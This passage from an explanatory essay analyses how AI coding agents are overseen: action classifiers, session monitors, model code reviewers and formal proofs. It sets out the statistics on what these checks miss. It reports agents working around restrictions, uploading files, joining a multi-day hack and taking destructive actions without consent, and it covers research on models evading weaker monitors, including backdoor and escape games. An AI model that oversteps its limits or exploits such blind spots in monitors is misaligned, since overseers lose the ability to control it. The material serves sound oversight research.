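Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees and on 52 real overeager ones. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the overeager ones.

A rate of 0.4% adds up over a long session. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in $n$ ordinary actions is $1-0.996^{\,n}$:

| Ordinary actions checked | Expected wrong blocks | Chance of at least one |
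|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 300 | 1.2 | 70% |
| 500 | 2.0 | 87% |

An agent that runs for hours will therefore probably have at least one action wrongly blocked. This is tolerable because the agent usually tries another approach, but it would not be if every block ended the session. Using only the quick first decision would be far more disruptive, because it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, or about 25 in a session with 300 checks. The second decision removes nearly all of these errors but raises the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

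The risk of a miss also grows with the number of overeager actions in a session. If the classifier misses each action independently with probability 17%, the chance that at least one of $k$ actions gets through is $1-0.83^{\,k}$, which is 17% for one action, 43% for three and 61% for five. Independence is a questionable assumption, because an agent may repeat an action that the classifier has already misjudged. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a change does not authorize the agent to overwrite a shared project's history. The 17% rate is also uncertain. It corresponds to about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%.

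What these rates mean in practice depends on how often agents attempt overeager actions, which nobody has measured. The table assumes 300 checked actions per session:

| Overeager share of checked actions | Share of blocks that are correct | Overeager actions missed per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68% | 510 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 51 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 5 |

The number of blocks doesn't show whether auto mode is stopping dangerous actions either. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Anthropic cites as evidence that auto mode is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, sessions with 26 ordinary checked actions each would produce the same figure even if no agent tried anything dangerous.

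Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the classifier with invented attacks inserted into real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. The miss rate across all the attacks, including some that Anthropic never saw, fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were more malicious than ordinary overeager behaviour, so the 7% does not replace the 17%.

### Reading whole sessions afterwards

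OpenAI also monitors how its own staff use coding agents. After each session, a monitor reads the complete record, including the agent's reasoning, actions and inputs. The system covers 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, and people review the more serious alerts within 30 minutes. When OpenAI disclosed the system, the main monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time. A monitor from the same family as the agent might share the agent's blind spots or might not report the agent. OpenAI therefore has several models read each session, including older ones.

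The monitor found agents that tried to work around restrictions or upload files to the public internet, usually in an apparent effort to finish the task. According to the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor had processed tens of millions of sessions in five months. None triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert, and many of those came from employees who were testing the system.

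Five months without incident is evidence only about the models and tasks of that period. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Auto mode and the internal monitor do different jobs:

| | Claude Code's auto mode | OpenAI's internal monitor |
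|---|---|---|
| Time of the judgement | Before each checked action runs | After the session |
| Evidence | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The whole session, including reasoning and command output |
| Response | Blocks the action | Alerts people |
| Best suited to | Single actions that exceed what the user authorized | Intentions and patterns that emerge over many turns |
| Main limitation | Can't see intentions that appear only in the reasoning | Can't prevent harm that has already happened |

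In the bug repair, the monitor could show afterwards whether the agent knew what it was deleting at turn 30, and developers could use that to improve the next version. The two designs also differ in whether they include the agent's reasoning. Anthropic excludes it because it might mislead the classifier, while OpenAI includes it because it might reveal a plan. The companies tested their systems on different sessions, so their figures don't show which approach is better. A company could use both designs, since each covers a weakness of the other.

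### The missing denominator

Measuring how well an overseer works requires both the number of problems it found and the number that existed. Deployment records contain only the first, so how many problems the overseer missed is unknown.

OpenAI's monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported through other channels, which sounds like evidence that it misses little. Biologists use similar reasoning to estimate animal populations. If two observers work independently and find $A$ and $B$ animals, with $M$ in common, the total is about

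$$N\approx\frac{A\times B}{M}$$

When the first observer has found everything the second one found, $M$ equals $B$ and the estimate is $A$, which implies that the first observer missed nothing. But employees and monitors are not independent, because both detect obvious incidents most easily.

Suppose there are 100 obvious incidents and 900 subtle ones. The monitor catches all the obvious ones and a tenth of the subtle ones, 190 in total. Employees report 20 incidents, all obvious. The monitor has flagged every reported incident but missed 81% of all incidents.

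The same problem affects auto mode's 17% miss rate. Anthropic collected the 52 overeager actions in the test from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The test therefore excludes actions that nobody noticed, and the miss rate applies only to overeager behaviour that people can recognize.

Comparisons between groups can similarly mislead if the groups are flagged at different rates. Anthropic re-examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But if the systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, they would catch such harm in about 6 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. Without the flagging rates, we can't tell from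 this comparison which mode is safer overall.

Public records also have gaps. SWE-chat includes only developers who installed a logging tool and saved its records, which *AgentLogs* (2026) says biases it towards successful sessions. *AgentLogs* avoids this selection by collecting 635,886 sessions directly from popular repositories, but nearly all of them come from GitHub's Copilot. Baumann and colleagues found an average success rating of 73 out of 100 in their sessions, but calculated that the true average would be 59 if their data had missed abandoned failures, rated zero, that made up 20% of all sessions.

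Different counting methods can also produce very different rates. Transluce found severe misconduct of each type in about 2% of sessions, while OpenAI's monitor raised moderate alerts in fewer than one session in 10,000. The agents, users and definitions all differed, so the gap does not show that OpenAI's agents behaved better or that its monitor missed anything.

When problems are planted, as in the trial with 1,053 testers, their number is known, but invented problems may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Another approach is to read a random sample of the sessions that raised no alarm. If $n$ such sessions contain no problem, one can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below $3/n$. After 300 clean sessions, the limit is 1%, which still allows up to 200,000 problem sessions among 20 million. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, people would have to read 30,000 clean sessions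 without overlooking anything. A language model could do the reading, but someone would then have to measure how often it misses problems.

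## Tests of oversight that must keep pace with capability

Suppose a team's coding agents take 1,000 turns a day and its engineers have time to judge 100 of them properly. If the agents take ten times as many turns and the engineers have no more time, the share they judge falls from 10% to 1%. The other 9,900 turns go unjudged unless machines judge them.

Machine verdicts make up the loss only as far as they are accurate. If half the turns are good and half bad, and a judge is right about each kind with probability $q$, a verdict carries $1-b(q)$ bits, where $b$ is the earlier formula for the information in a pass-or-fail result:

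| Judge's accuracy | Bits per verdict | Verdicts needed to match one perfect verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 34 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

If the judge is right 70% of the time, each of the 10,000 turns yields about 0.13 bits, slightly more than the 0.1 that the engineers supplied before the growth. At 60% accuracy, each turn yields only 0.04 bits. A modest loss of accuracy on harder work can therefore cancel most of the benefit of judging every turn.

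This calculation optimistically assumes that the engineers are always right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing coding agents ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. Overseers like these can't rely on their own doubts to decide which turns need a closer look.

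### More verdicts or more independent ones

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If $k$ judges score the same turn and the errors of any two have correlation $c$, averaging their scores removes as much noise as

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}$$

independent judges would. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two. Several copies of one model reading the same text probably have highly correlated errors. A test run, a type checker and a person are more likely to fail in different places.

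Adding reviewers catches fewer additional flaws when the reviewers share blind spots. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.8%. If half of each reviewer's misses are flaws that none of the three can recognize, together they miss about 10%.

Machines can also pass doubtful cases to people, but this uses the same fixed supply of attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less careful as requests accumulate. In the model, referring more actions to the reviewer initially reduces the danger that gets through, but eventually increases it because the overloaded reviewer approves nearly everything. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it isn't evidence about people. The assumption is plausible, though, because the testers in Anthropic's approval trial caught fewer dangerous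 commands late in a session.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. Better tools increase a company's capacity for oversight, but the company may still skip it to save time or money. The gap can also widen if automation increases the need faster than the capacity.

### How success changes with the capability gap

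Harder work creates a separate problem, because an agent may produce faults that its overseer can't recognize however much time it has. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with games between two language models. The Guard tries to oversee, and the Houdini, usually the more capable model, tries to get past it. The researchers played many models against each other in both roles and gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. The Guard's chance of winning is

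$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

where $E_G$ and $E_H$ are the two ratings. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

They then compared these ratings with the models' general Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. In their account, skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when better play is no longer possible. The slopes for Guards and Houdinis show which role gains more from general progress.

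Engels and colleagues also calculated the prospects for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The last column gives its chance of success when the final model is 400 general Elo points above the first overseer:

| Game | Guard's task | Effect of general ability on the ratings | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
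| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guards improve, Houdinis stay flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden killer among the players | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault in a program | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | Guards improve, Houdinis stay mostly flat | 9.4% |

All four rates fall further for stronger final models. Even the debate result depends on the questions, since ability made little difference to either side on one of the four question sets.

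Adding intermediate overseers helps only up to a point, because every step must succeed and the probabilities multiply. In one of the paper's example settings, a Guard has a 200-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, but the final model is 500 points more capable than the first Guard. Each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. The formula then gives:

| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all steps succeed |
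|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% |
| 5 | 64% | 11% |
| 10 | 70% | 3% |

The Backdoor Code result is the most relevant to coding agents, and it is less alarming than its slopes suggest. Stronger Houdinis won more often because they more often wrote a working backdoor, but their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the Guard. The steep slope therefore reflects programming skill more than skill at concealment. However, the programs were competition exercises, and the backdoors were often obvious to people. An attack in a real repository could be spread over several files, so the 10% result from this one simple game is not a forecast for code review.

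Newer studies suggest that how a weak overseer works can matter as much as its general ability. In *Interactive Monitoring* (2026), monitors questioned agents about their observed behaviour. In all six pairings where the monitor scored below the agent on a general capability index, intensive questioning reduced how often the agent completed a side task, compared with a condition based on the expectation of oversight. The two stronger monitors achieved larger reductions than the weakest one. The comparison covered only ten tasks, and the monitors also differed in what they asked and how often, so it can't isolate the effect of the capability gap.

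*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models as safety monitors. On average, they fell 39 percentage points short of the best achievable accuracy, which a 20-line program could reach. The shortfall showed no clear relation to capability, although a sample of nine models could reveal only a large effect. When the researchers told the models what to compare, accuracy rose to almost 100%. The models could make the right comparison but did not identify it on their own. That kind of failure is easier to fix than a lack of ability, if someone knows in advance what the monitor should look for.

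### A reviewer for every change

OpenAI has tried to keep up with the volume of code by training a model to review it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes this reviewer, which is part of the company's Codex models. The reviewer reads each proposed change, or pull request, and comments on likely bugs. It reviews every pull request inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 a day from outside the company.

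A reviewer that reported every suspicion would use up the attention it was meant to save. OpenAI therefore wants findings that maximize

$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}}-C_{\text{check}}-P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false}}$$

where $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the cost that a correct finding avoids, $C_{\text{check}}$ is the cost of having a person check it, and $C_{\text{false}}$ is the damage from a false alarm. A finding is worth reporting when this value is positive, which means when

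$$P(\text{correct})>\frac{C_{\text{check}}+C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{saved}}+C_{\text{false}}}$$

Suppose a correct finding saves an hour, checking it takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes by reducing trust. The reviewer should report a finding if it is more than 37.5% sure the finding is correct. If checking takes 30 minutes, the threshold rises to 62.5%, and if checking takes an hour, no finding is worth reporting.

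Trębacz (2025), in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described comments that had seemed wrong until an hour of investigation showed that the reviewer was right. If agents write code that people find harder to understand, checking the reviewer's findings will take longer, and a reviewer that follows the formula will have to withhold more of its correct findings unless the bugs also become more expensive, which would raise $C_{\text{saved}}$.

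The reviewer improved when it had access to more evidence, and this took no additional human time. Earlier systems usually saw only the changed lines and a little of the surrounding code. GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI gave it the whole repository and let it run code. Running code also provides some independent evidence, because the result does not depend on how the model reads the program.

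The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes entirely by itself. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on people's pull requests. Many comments are therefore useful, but these figures don't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses.

To estimate how many bugs the reviewer misses, Trębacz and colleagues gave it changes with known bugs and varied how much computation it could use. The reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs even with a small fraction of the computation the agent had used to write the code. As its computation was reduced, however, its detection rate fell faster on code by Codex than on code by people. The test included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it couldn't measure how well the reviewer finds bugs that people overlook.

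The most serious threat to this signal is that the same underlying model writes the code and reviews it. The reviewer improves along with the coder, which helps it keep up, but one misunderstanding could cause a bug and also hide it from review. OpenAI checks for this by comparing how often the reviewer finds real issues in code written by Codex and by people, and considers it similarly effective on both. That comparison would not reveal an agent that had learned to write bugs the reviewer overlooks, because comments on its other bugs could still lead to fixes at the usual rate. A fall in later bug fixes would be better evidence. OpenAI reports one but gives no figures, and better code generation could also explain it.

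Developers can also weaken the signal by treating a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. Trębacz reported that some people had already started to do this.

OpenAI uses one checker to train agents and a separate reviewer to help people oversee them. The training checker can use extra information about the task and can raise more false alarms, since no person has to investigate them. In deployment, too many false alarms would lead developers to ignore the reviewer. An agent trained hard to pass a single checker might also learn habits that make human-facing review worse.

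### Code that a weaker reviewer can check

Developers can restrict how agents write code instead of strengthening the reviewer. *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) proposes enforcing strict conventions with software, because an agent may ignore written instructions. Linters flag suspicious code, and type checkers check that each function gets the kind of data it expects. Both reject code that breaks the rules, and other tools check values while the program runs. Each rejection is a process signal that takes almost no human attention, and an agent can't avoid it by becoming more persuasive.

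The conventions also make the remaining flaws easier to see. For example, if a score must lie between 0 and 1 but a function is specified only as returning a number, a reviewer can see without running any code that the specification is too broad.

Winninger tested this on a Python program of about 500 lines, using an ordinary version and a constrained version that behaved identically. Both contained the same 11 planted flaws, which the ordinary tests and the enforced rules did not detect. The reviewer was Gemma 4 e4b, a small open model with too little working memory to review the whole program at once. It read one function at a time and answered separate questions, such as whether the code did what its description said. In half of the trials, it could also use a 200-line tool to look up descriptions of other parts of the program.

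| Version | Without the lookup tool | With the lookup tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 6 of 11 flaws found (54.5%), 100% precision | 9 of 11 (81.8%), 100% precision |
| Constrained code | 9 of 11 (81.8%), 88.9% precision | 10 of 11 (90.9%), 95.7% precision |

Precision is the share of the reviewer's alarms that were correct. The constraints and the tool each helped, but together they raised the number of flaws caught only from six to ten. Of the four additional flaws, one involved several files and three broke program-wide rules. In the ordinary version, those rules were in a separate document that the reviewer did not see while reading a function, whereas in the constrained version they were next to the code. Part of the gain may therefore come from showing the reviewer the relevant rule, much as the monitors in *The Oversight Gap* improved when they were told what to compare.

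The result also depends on the review prompt. With an earlier prompt that covered everything in a single pass, the reviewer found 4 of 8 flaws in the constrained code with the tool and 5 of 8 in the ordinary code without it. Winninger calls the experiment preliminary and concludes that the review procedure matters as much as the constraints. The program also had a planted flaw about every 45 lines. Such flaws are much rarer in real code, so the same number of false alarms per function would make most alarms wrong.

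Reviewing functions one at a time would give a weaker signal in larger projects. The number of reviews grows in proportion to the number of functions, but a capable agent could write functions that are each correct and cause harm only in combination. The number of pairs grows much faster, from 1,225 in a program with 50 functions to 124,750 in one with 500. Rules can limit which functions interact, but only if they cover the interactions that matter. Someone also has to protect the rules, because an agent that can edit the linter's settings can remove the check.

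### Asking the user smaller questions

Reviewing code does not help much if the agent has built the wrong thing. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) try to get better information from the user before the coding agent starts. Their method divides a request, such as a website for smart lighting, into a tree of small decisions. For each one, an interviewing agent asks the user to choose between options or rank them, and the user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The interviewing agent uses the answers to revise the remaining questions. Finally, a model turns the user's preferences into a requirements document for the coding agent.

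The researchers measured alignment as the share of the user's true requirements that the document satisfied. They took 37 real websites and treated a description of each as what the user wanted. A language model played the user, and another judged the documents.

| Model writing the document | No questions | Free-form chat | Tree of decisions | Gain over chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 | 33% |
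| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 | 54% |

The reported 54% improvement is therefore the best of three results, and it is measured against a weak baseline. For Gemini, free-form chat was worse than asking no questions, and the gain over asking no questions was 19%. For Claude, that gain was less than 4%. Easier questions explain only part of the benefit. On the websites' core functions, multiple-choice questions alone added 4.7 points to GPT-5's score, and updating the tree with a small model added another 11.7.

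The researchers also had a coding agent build websites from the documents. A language model scored these sites at 0.656 and sites built without questions at 0.338. Human judges, who scored only the sites that could be put online, gave 0.520 and 0.453. The gain was almost five times as large in the model's scores. Some of that gap may arise because the model and the humans scored different sets of sites, but an overseer who had only the model's scores might have greatly overestimated the benefit.

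The evidence from real users is limited. One non-expert worked through ten cases, and the documents matched the requirements better as the number of answers grew. Zhou and colleagues also trained the interviewing agent, penalizing it for questions that the simulated user answered with "don't care". This raised the average score only from 0.527 to 0.536, and adding an expert's evaluation raised it to 0.559. An agent could reduce the penalty by asking questions on which every user has an opinion, even if the answers revealed little.

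User attention is again the limit. The tree can grow with the project, but if each of 20 decisions leads to four more detailed ones, the user has 80 more questions to answer. As agents take on more technical work, users will probably answer "don't know" more often, leaving those decisions to the agent. The agent also chooses which options to present, so it could steer the result without contradicting the user. Zhou and colleagues warn that the method can amplify an early misunderstanding. They did not fully study supervision of the code itself.

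### Proofs and their specifications

Formal verification addresses the problem of volume more directly. An agent writes a proof that a program has a certain property, and a small, fixed checker verifies every step. People don't have to read the proof, and a more capable agent can't make the checker accept an invalid step by sounding convincing. The checker can also give feedback on unfinished work by rejecting each step that doesn't follow.

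Agents can now formally verify software on a large scale. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs large numbers of unusual inputs. The proofs cover the compiled code, which is what the machine runs, so a fault in the compiler can't invalidate them.

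According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic's proofs show only that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. They apply to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They don't show that the libraries compute the right answers, except where a test program checks for that.

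Someone still has to check that the specification, the formal statement of what the proof must show, expresses the right property. Anthropic and Theorem avoided writing most specifications from scratch by using software to convert existing OSS-Fuzz tests into specifications, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. The proofs ran to about 180 million lines, and in the process Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed. Reviewers must trust the original tests, the conversion, the model of the machine and the proof checker, but they can reuse the last three for every library.

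People have more to read when the properties being proved are richer. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved key security properties of the software library behind the Signal messaging app. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions that people have to trust. At 200 lines an hour, an expert would need 130 hours to review the trusted part and 32,500 to review the proofs. Checking the proofs by machine therefore reduces human review time by a factor of about 250. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the checker accepted only proofs of the approved versions.

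Reviewing a specification takes effort. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes verifying a cryptographic protocol. Most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which needed dozens of rounds of review. Succinct still found reviewing them significantly easier than checking the original argument by hand.

A valid proof can show almost nothing useful if the specification is weak. For example, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies a specification that requires only that a sorting function's output be in order. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems with human-written specifications. They found 80 of the specifications arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. Another 13 problems had descriptions with more than one defensible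 reading, so no proof could settle which one the user meant.

Agents did much of the work in that audit, and the best of them wrote specifications that Sosso and colleagues counted as arguably valid for 98.8% of the problems. Models may therefore help people find mistakes in specifications. But if one model writes the program, the specification and the review of the specification, the proof shows only that the program matches that model's reading of the task. A person or a differently built system has to supply independent evidence of what the user wanted.

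Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, expects the volume of specifications to become the new bottleneck. Experts used to examine the few verified systems closely, and other researchers built on them, which exposed errors over time. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than experts can examine that closely. Because a proof covers every possible input, a single mistake in a definition or a machine model can undermine all of it. By contrast, a person can usually confirm a bug report by reproducing the bug.

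Some work has no useful specification. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, whose quality depends on taste and on who uses it. If agents prove more about software like databases but spend more of their time on interfaces, proofs will cover a smaller share of their work. A proof also covers the finished program, not the session that produced it, so it would not reveal the destructive command at turn 30 of the bug repair.
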